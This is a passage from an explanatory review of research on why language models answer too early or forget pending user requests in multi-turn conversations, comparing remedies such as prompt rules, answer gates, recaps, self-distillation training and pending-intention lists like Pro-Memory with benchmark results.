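Huang and colleagues then looked for the same effect, which they call context pollution, in real conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged it in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%). Most often, GPT-5.2 kept the content or style of an earlier reply after the user had asked for something else. To rule out length as the cause, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The effect disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. But a model can't reuse code from a reply that has been removed, and the effect might have disappeared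 in some cases on a second attempt with nothing changed. The maths result is better evidence because each answer was either right or wrong.

In everyday conversations, a model's earlier replies help as well as harm its later answers. GPT-5.2's answers were worse on average when its earlier replies were removed, especially when the user was following up on something. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary avoided much of the loss. When a request is pending, removing a premature verdict would help, but removing "When you send the second contract, I'll compare the two" could delete the clearest record of what the user is waiting for.

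This account predicts that a model will make a biased comparison after giving an early verdict, and perhaps that it will write a silent acceptance email, because it may treat the choice as settled. It doesn't explain why the model gave the verdict, or the missed reminders in TriggerBench, where the model had usually given no earlier answer that could mislead it.

### Telling the explanations apart

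Each explanation predicts that a different change to the job-offer conversation, or to the model, would help.

| Explanation | Change to make | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for the next reply | Train the same model on whole conversations in which documents arrive late | Fewer early recommendations |
| No cue for recall | Have the user name the second company when asking for the email | More notes about the missing contract |
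| A full reply to every message | Let the model send a brief acknowledgement or nothing | Fewer early recommendations |
| Earlier answers | Delete the model's recommendation of the first job | A fairer comparison and more notes |

No published study has tested all four explanations on the same conversations. Judging from existing research, short-sighted rewards seem the most likely reason for recommending a job too soon, and the model's own recommendation then makes the error harder to undo. A weak cue and a competing request are more plausible explanations for the silent email, and they probably compound each other. The chat format has the least direct evidence.

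### Ability or habit

A model may fail to mention the contract out of habit, which a one-sentence instruction might change, or because it can't keep track of the contract even when asked to watch for it.

Many of the failures look like habit. Shaikh and colleagues built a benchmark called RIFTS from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat, using a forecasting model to predict whether each user would go on to correct, clarify or follow up. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked a suitable question in only 2.2% of the cases labelled as needing one. Some of those cases hardly needed one, such as "What causes tailbone pain?", which a model can usefully answer straight away. But Llama 3.1 8B, which had scored as low as the others, reached an overall score of 54.5% when a forecaster chose whether to add an instruction to ask. Even a small model can therefore ask good questions when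 told to. However, the forecaster decided when it should ask, and was built in the same way as the one that had picked the test messages, which inflates the result.

Wu and colleagues gave three models questions about a text, some ambiguous and some clear. Their data offer a way to separate a model's ability to recognize when clarification is needed from its tendency to ask for it.

| Model | Asked when ambiguous (%) | Asked when clear (%) |
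|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3 | 9.6 |
| CollabLLM | 52.8 | 27.7 |
| GPT-4o | 15.4 | 4.4 |

CollabLLM asked clarifying questions far more often than GPT-4o, including many more needless ones. Psychologists use d′ to measure how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, regardless of how readily they respond. Here it is about 0.69 for GPT-4o, 0.66 for CollabLLM and 0.32 for the original Llama. GPT-4o could therefore tell ambiguous questions from clear ones as well as the model trained to ask, but it asked less often. Training improved Llama's judgement as well as its willingness to ask. None of the three was good at telling the questions apart, since a d′ of 0.7 means a great deal of overlap between the two kinds.

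Evidence of a limit comes from long conversations. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment with explicit requests for a heads-up at 40,000 tokens, which should remove most of the habit because the model no longer has to guess that the user wants a heads-up. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 gave one, in percent.

| Situation | Short, heads-up requested | 40,000 tokens, heads-up requested | 40,000 tokens, no request |
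|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten object or similar | 100.0 | 80.6 | 31.5 |
| The same, with a competing request | 60.2 | 40.7 | 13.0 |
| Unfinished task | 98.2 | 89.3 | 73.2 |
| The same, with a competing request | 73.2 | 23.2 | 0.0 |

In the first row, asking GPT-4.1 for a heads-up recovered 49 of the 68 points it lost in long conversations, so habit explains at most about 70% of the loss. The share may be lower, because the request also adds words that make the remark easier to find. In the last row, GPT-4.1 never returned to the unfinished task unprompted and did so less than a quarter of the time when explicitly asked, so an instruction to be more forthcoming would not fix that failure.

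This limit is higher for newer models. At 40,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 with long reasoning gave 92.6% of reminders without any request from the user, and 78.3% when it also had another question to answer. It passed only 39.8% of the negative controls, slightly fewer than in short conversations. To improve that model, a developer would have to teach it not to bring up matters that are already settled.

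## What makes models wait, remember and follow up

If a model answers too early out of habit, an instruction to wait should help, and a developer can add one in minutes. Other fixes need extra software or new training. In 2026 researchers tried all three approaches, mostly on small or mid-sized models.

### Telling the model to wait

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, tested four methods that leave the model itself unchanged, using 103 of the maths problems that Laban and Hayashi had cut into pieces. Two of the methods change the system prompt. The "rule" prompt tells the model not to assume a value or compute an answer while any quantity is missing, and to answer as soon as it has them all. The "self-check" prompt tells the model to start each reply with a label showing whether it is ready to answer, and only replies marked as ready count as answers. The other two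 methods add a judge, GPT-4o-mini in one and the tested model itself in the other, which reads the conversation before each reply and decides whether the model may answer.

The table shows the percentage of problems that five open models solved.

| Model | In pieces, no change | Rule | Self-check | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Model as its own judge | All pieces in one message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
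| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.2 | 29.4 | 27.2 | 28.5 | 30.7 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7 | 31.3 | 39.9 | 36.8 | 4.4 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.9 | 54.1 | 51.6 | 45.6 | 37.7 | 85.0 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 54.4 | 61.3 | 56.1 | 37.9 | 30.0 | 82.2 |
| Phi-4 14B | 61.2 | 67.9 | 68.2 | 42.5 | 63.0 | 89.4 |

A conversation that ends without an answer counts as a failure, so a method that makes the model wait too long can lower the score. Llama 3.1 8B probably scored 4.4% because, as the judge, it almost never allowed an answer.

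Chen and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind are not enough. That conclusion is reasonable for the judges, but the two prompts hurt only the three smaller models. The rule raised both larger models' scores by nearly seven points, although these models still scored about 21 points lower than they did with everything in one message. Even larger models may follow such a rule better, but the study doesn't show how it would affect a model much stronger than Phi-4.

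### Blocking early answers

A developer can also reject an early answer outright. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) tries this with logic puzzles about a fictional Alice. The model must find out whether Alice has a certain trait, such as being smart. It gets rules like "if Alice is plain and proud, she is smart", and can ask about one other trait per turn. The researchers can calculate from the rules how many traits, k, the model may need to ask about.

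In 400 puzzles with k = 3, the model had to ask at least three questions before answering. Any earlier answer was rejected, and the model was told to ask again. It wasn't told which traits to ask about, and it could answer at any point after the third question. The table shows the percentage of puzzles in which the model had learned enough to determine the answer by the time it stopped asking.

| Model | Free to answer | Early answers rejected |
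|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 56.0 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 27.5 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-20B (high) | 81.8 | 82.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8 | 88.7 |

Both Qwen models improved significantly, but the other two models' gains could be due to chance. The larger Qwen model still lacked a necessary fact in nearly half of the puzzles, because three questions don't help if they are about the wrong traits. The rejections also made models ask more questions than the rule required. Huang and colleagues suggest that a rejection signals that the model lacks information, which makes it more careful afterwards.

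A milder intervention showed a similar pattern. The standard prompt for these puzzles includes a warning that the information may be insufficient. Without this warning, the share of cases in which Qwen3-4B-Thinking gathered enough information fell by 14 percentage points, while GPT-5-mini showed no measurable change. Stronger models may already check whether they have enough information without being warned.

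An ordinary chat application has no access to k, so it can't use this block as it stands. Blocking is easier when the user has promised to send something, because they have said exactly what is missing. An application could reject any recommendation until the second contract arrives or the user decides to go ahead without it. But it would first have to detect the promise, and it would still have to allow explanations of garden leave.

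Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built a gate in October that uses a simple classifier to estimate the probability that information is missing, based on the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt. If the probability is above 50%, the model asks one clarifying question instead of answering. The researchers tested the gate in 423 conversations in which a simulated user revealed a task piece by piece and answered the model's questions. They compared it with a recap, which restates all the user's messages before the final answer.

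| Result (%) | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature answers, no gate | 98 | 99 | 94 | 92 |
| Premature answers, gate | 43 | 62 | 23 | 69 |
| Tasks solved, no gate | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
| Tasks solved, gate | 69.3 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 |
| Tasks solved, recap | 83.7 | 82.5 | 63.1 | 85.6 |

The gate prevented many premature answers with every model, but only two models solved significantly more tasks with it, and Qwen did worse. Premature answers had done little harm without the gate. Conversations that contained one ended correctly about as often as the others, because the models revised their answers when the rest of the information came. This resembles the medical cases in MINT more than Laban and Hayashi's results. Even a gate that always detected correctly whether information was missing would have raised the share of tasks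 solved by at most eight percentage points over the real one.

The recap did at least as well as the gate with all four models and is much simpler, since it needs no access to the model's internals. An application could add one when the second contract arrives. A recap might also help with the acceptance email by putting the user's promise right next to the request, although nobody has tested this. A gate could still be worthwhile where the early answer itself is dangerous, such as when a user might resign because of it.

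### Training a model to defer

*Found in Conversation* is named after its training method, which has two stages. In the first, Chen and colleagues took school maths problems that were not in the test, cut them into pieces, and prepared a reply to each piece. Every reply before the last piece arrives is a deferral. GPT-4o-mini wrote the deferrals in many styles so that the model would not just memorise a phrase. Early deferrals say only that more information is needed. Later ones may ask for a particular fact, provided that a judge confirms it is both missing and necessary. In the snowball problem, a late deferral might ask whether any snowballs melt.

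The reply to the last piece is a full solution, which the model itself wrote when given all the pieces in one message. The researchers kept only the correct solutions, then fine-tuned the model, adjusting it to imitate the prepared replies.

After this stage, Llama 3.1 8B solved 55.6% of the problems given in pieces, up from 44.7% but still well below the 71.5% it had solved when given each problem in a single message. It had learned to wait but tended to keep waiting after it had every piece, which Chen and colleagues call over-deferral. They attribute this to training on conversations that the model had not produced itself. The mix of replies may also contribute, because five of the six prepared replies to a six-piece problem are deferrals, so a model that imitates them gets much more practice at holding back than at answering.

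### A model that teaches itself

The second stage is self-distillation. In ordinary distillation, a weaker model learns from a stronger one. Here the teacher and the student start from the same model, and the teacher's advantage is that it sees all the pieces in one message. The training works like this:

1. The teacher reads the complete list of pieces and writes a solution.
2. The student receives the pieces one at a time and writes its own reply to each, until it has the same information as the teacher.
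3. Both go through the teacher's solution, and at each position they assign a probability to every possible next token.
4. The training adjusts the student so that its probabilities move closer to the teacher's.

The quantity that the training reduces, called the loss, is the average disagreement per token:

L = (1/|Y|) Σ JS(p_t, q_t), summed over all t in Y.

Y is the set of token positions in the solution, p_t the teacher's probabilities at position t, and q_t the student's. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

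JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q).

So m is the average of the two, and each KL term measures how far one of them is from that average. Suppose the solution to the snowball problem has reached the number of hours. The teacher gives "five" a probability of 0.9 and "three" 0.1. The student guessed three hours before it heard about the melting, and gives "five" only 0.2 and "three" 0.8. The divergence at this position is about 0.28. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, it falls to about 0.01, and it would be zero if the two agreed exactly. (The probabilities are invented.)

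The loss covers only the final solution, so the student gets no direct feedback on its earlier replies. But those replies stay in the conversation, and the student has to learn to reach the right answer despite them. Training with the student's own replies seems to matter, because Llama 3.1 8B reached 71.7% with them and 60.0% with prewritten deferrals in their place. Ordinary distillation from a stronger teacher, Llama 3.1 8B, was no substitute and lowered the 3B model's score from 39.2% to 30.7%.

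Chen and colleagues measure success by the recovery rate, the share of the original loss in performance that training wins back:

R = (trained model, in pieces − original, in pieces) / (original, one message − original, in pieces).

Qwen2.5 7B originally solved 85.0% of the problems from one message and 58.9% in pieces. After training, it solved 78.7% in pieces, so

R = (78.7 − 58.9) / (85.0 − 58.9) = 19.8 / 26.1 ≈ 76%.

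Across the five models, the recovery rate was between 75% and 100%. The study's headline figure of 92–100% is a different measure, which divides the trained model's score on prompts given in pieces by the original model's score on prompts given in one message. For Qwen, that is 78.7 / 85.0 ≈ 93%. This looks more impressive partly because Qwen already scored 69% on this measure before training.

The second stage also reduced over-deferral. The fully trained models never attempted an answer in 0.9% to 3.3% of conversations, compared with 5.0% to 22.2% for the original models. Four of the five models also used 17% to 33% fewer tokens, because a short deferral replaces a long wrong solution.

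After this training, the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, fell from 60.2% to 52.6% on problems given as a list in one message, so it now did better when the same facts came in pieces. The other four models' scores on single messages changed by at most 4.4 points. The new behaviour carried over to other tasks with a little extra training. After training on at most 201 examples of database queries, Phi-4 rose from 38.5% to 82.2% on queries that users described in pieces.

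Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to hold back. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) describes training on whole simulated conversations. A reward for correct answers alone would encourage the model to attempt one at every turn, so the method adds a reward for abstaining. Chen and colleagues object that simulating whole conversations takes a lot of computation and that a single score at the end doesn't show which reply was at fault. Their own method avoids the scoring problem but still requires some of that computation, because the student model has to write every intermediate reply.

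A model trained this way might still mishandle the two contracts. In the training conversations, the user never raises an unrelated subject and the missing facts always arrive. The model learns to defer its entire reply, so it might put off explaining garden leave too. The training also doesn't cover what to do when the user asks for an acceptance email and the contract hasn't come. An obvious next step would be to add conversations where the user raises an unrelated subject and others where the missing facts never arrive.

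### Keeping a list of pending intentions

A model that has learned to wait can still fail to recall the missing contract twenty messages later. Memory systems that retrieve similar text can miss such requests too, as one did with the anniversary toast in TriggerBench. An alternative is to record each pending request separately and check the records whenever something happens.

Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, built such a list in September for small language models. Each record has the form (φ, α, σ), where φ is the trigger, α the action, and σ the status, which is pending, done or cancelled. For the promised contract, φ would be its arrival and α the comparison. The system takes four steps whenever something new happens:

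- **Form:** the model turns new commitments into records.
- **Revise:** the model reschedules, changes or cancels existing records if the user has said so.
- **Filter:** ordinary program code removes records that cannot be due yet.
- **Decide:** the model looks up any hidden information it needs and chooses the actions that are due, and the code marks them as done.

In this division, the model handles the language and code reliably does the bookkeeping. Zhao and Wu tested it on PM-Bench, the simulated week of errands. The table shows total false alarms over the benchmark's 80 steps.

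| Model | Set-F1, no list (%) | Set-F1, list (%) | False alarms, no list | False alarms, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 67.7 | 82.9 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemma-E2B | 4.2 | 66.2 | 11 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.4 | 70.1 | 15 | 31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.8 | 57.2 | 48 | 38 |

The list helped every model, though Qwen3.5-4B also raised twice as many false alarms with it. With DeepSeek-Chat, the agent completed all seven tasks that the user had announced on an earlier day, compared with three without the list. Six ordinary memory systems all lowered DeepSeek-Chat's score, to between 46.5% and 58.3%, compared with having no memory system. However, DeepSeek-Chat needed 16.4 minutes for the week with the list, compared with 1.3 minutes without it.

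Zhao and Wu say small models overtake the best published large-model system, but the 65.1% they use for that system is Liu and Gabriel's average over eight models. Liu and Gabriel's best single result is GPT-5.4's 79.1%. None of the small models comes near that, and DeepSeek-Chat with the list beats it by less than four points.

### The promised contract in Pro-Memory

Pro-Memory, the system that Bei and colleagues published in November, keeps a similar list of goals, conditions and supporting messages. When a new message arrives, the model compares it with the relevant records and makes a judgement about each:

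- **Act** if the goal is still open and the new message gives enough reason to do something about it.
- **Observe** if a specific fact is missing and the system has a permitted way to look it up.
- **Wait** in other cases.

Two further judgements, "satisfied" and "invalidated", close a record. The model that writes the replies works independently of the list, so it can answer a question about pensions without checking any record.

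Suppose Pro-Memory stores one record for the job offers, with the comparison as the goal and the second contract's arrival as the condition. The table shows what Pro-Memory's rules imply for different messages, though Bei and colleagues did not test this conversation.

| The user's message | Judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll send the second contract tonight. What does garden leave mean?" | None yet | The system creates the record and the model explains the term |
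| A question about pensions | Wait | The model answers it and the record stays open |
| "Here it is," with the contract | Act | The model compares the contracts and the system closes the record |
| "I've turned the other company down" | Invalidated | The system removes the record and nobody mentions the contract again |
| "Write an email accepting the first offer," with no contract sent | Wait | The model writes the email without comment |

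The last row is the silent acceptance email again. The condition was that the contract arrive, and it hasn't, so by its own rules the system should wait. Zhao and Wu's list would fail the same way, because its code would remove the record before the model decided anything. Even an accurate record of what the user is waiting for doesn't help if it names only the expected trigger.

Pro-Memory offers a way around this. The user also asked for help choosing a job, and the system could store that as a separate goal without a condition. An acceptance email is directly relevant to that goal, so the model could judge that it should act. The record doesn't fix an action in advance, so the model could add a note that the second contract is missing. Pro-Memory gives priority to the replying model's planned response and adds its own contribution, so the user would get both the email and the note. Observing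 could also help. An assistant with access to the user's inbox could check whether the contract had arrived by email, and in a plain chat the developer could allow the model to ask.

The result then depends on how the system words its records on the first evening. Bei and colleagues tell it not to invent conditions that the user's words don't support. That is a sensible precaution against false alarms, but it also stops the system from adding "or when the user is about to accept an offer" to the condition.

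### How much of the gain comes from the list

On PM-Bench, Pro-Memory improved Claude Sonnet 4.5 on every measure.

| Measure | No memory system | Pro-Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Set-F1 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Share of tasks missed | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| False alarms per step | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Misses and false alarms rarely fall together. In TriggerBench, the stricter and looser prompts mostly reduced one and increased the other. In one case from PM-Bench, the agent has to call an insurance desk at a set time, and the user later cancels the call. Pro-Memory did not propose the call too early or after the cancellation. Two other memory systems proposed it too early because something related had come up, and one proposed it again after the cancellation.

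Pro-Memory's lead over the best rival is much smaller than its lead over using no memory system. A system called RWM, in which a separate agent inserts reminders, reached 0.73 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and raised slightly fewer false alarms. Pro-Memory also had the advantage of learning from the evaluator's feedback after each simulated day, which the rivals could not do. In repeated runs with three models, its average lead over the strongest rival was 3.9 points with this feedback and 1.9 without.

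The gain may come largely from making the model check, before it acts, what the user originally asked for and whether the time has come. Remembering the intentions seems to matter less. When Bei and colleagues made the system discard its pending intentions at every new event, Set-F1 fell by only about two points with both Claude models they tested, probably because the replying model can still find many of the tasks in the conversation. With Claude Haiku 4.5, Set-F1 fell by 8.5 points and false alarms more than doubled when the system judged each intention from the most recent messages instead of the messages linked to it.

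Pro-Memory looks less effective on a second benchmark, ProactiveBench, where it mainly made the model offer help more often. The benchmark shows an agent a stream of someone's coding or writing activity, and the agent must decide when to offer help that nobody has asked for. Pro-Memory raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 score from 0.17 to 0.74, but the share of correct decisions barely changed, from 67.0% to 68.2%. Without a memory system, the model rarely offered help and missed most opportunities. With Pro-Memory, it made far more offers, and the model acting as judge rejected 39% of them.

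### Steps repaired and models tested

The remedies address different parts of the task, and the studies tested them on different models.

| Remedy | Step it repairs | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to wait | Withholding the answer | Five open models, 3 to 14 billion parameters |
| Rejecting early answers | Withholding the answer | Three open models and GPT-5-mini |
| Gate on internal activity | Withholding the answer | Four open models, 8 to 12 billion parameters |
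| Recap | Using information that came in pieces | The same four |
| *Found in Conversation* | Both of the above | Five open models, 3 to 14 billion parameters |
| Zhao and Wu's list | Keeping the request open and acting on it | DeepSeek-Chat and three small models |
| Pro-Memory | Keeping the request open and acting on it | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 |

None of them was designed to help a model notice a promise. The maths conversations contain no promises, and PM-Bench states its errands outright. A list can't hold a request the model never recognised. In TriggerBench, an explicit request for a heads-up avoided this problem only because the user did the noticing. Running either list on the TriggerBench conversations would show whether it captures passing remarks, and the negative controls would show how often it leads the model to raise settled matters.

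Nobody has published a test of these remedies on the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Bei and colleagues used GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to help run their experiments, but did not test Pro-Memory on either. The strongest models may benefit less. GPT-5-mini hardly benefited when Huang and colleagues rejected its early answers, and GPT-5.3-Codex without aids did slightly better on PM-Bench than Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Pro-Memory. With a closed model, outside developers can add an instruction, a recap or a list, but only the company that owns the model can read its internal activity or retrain it on its own answers.
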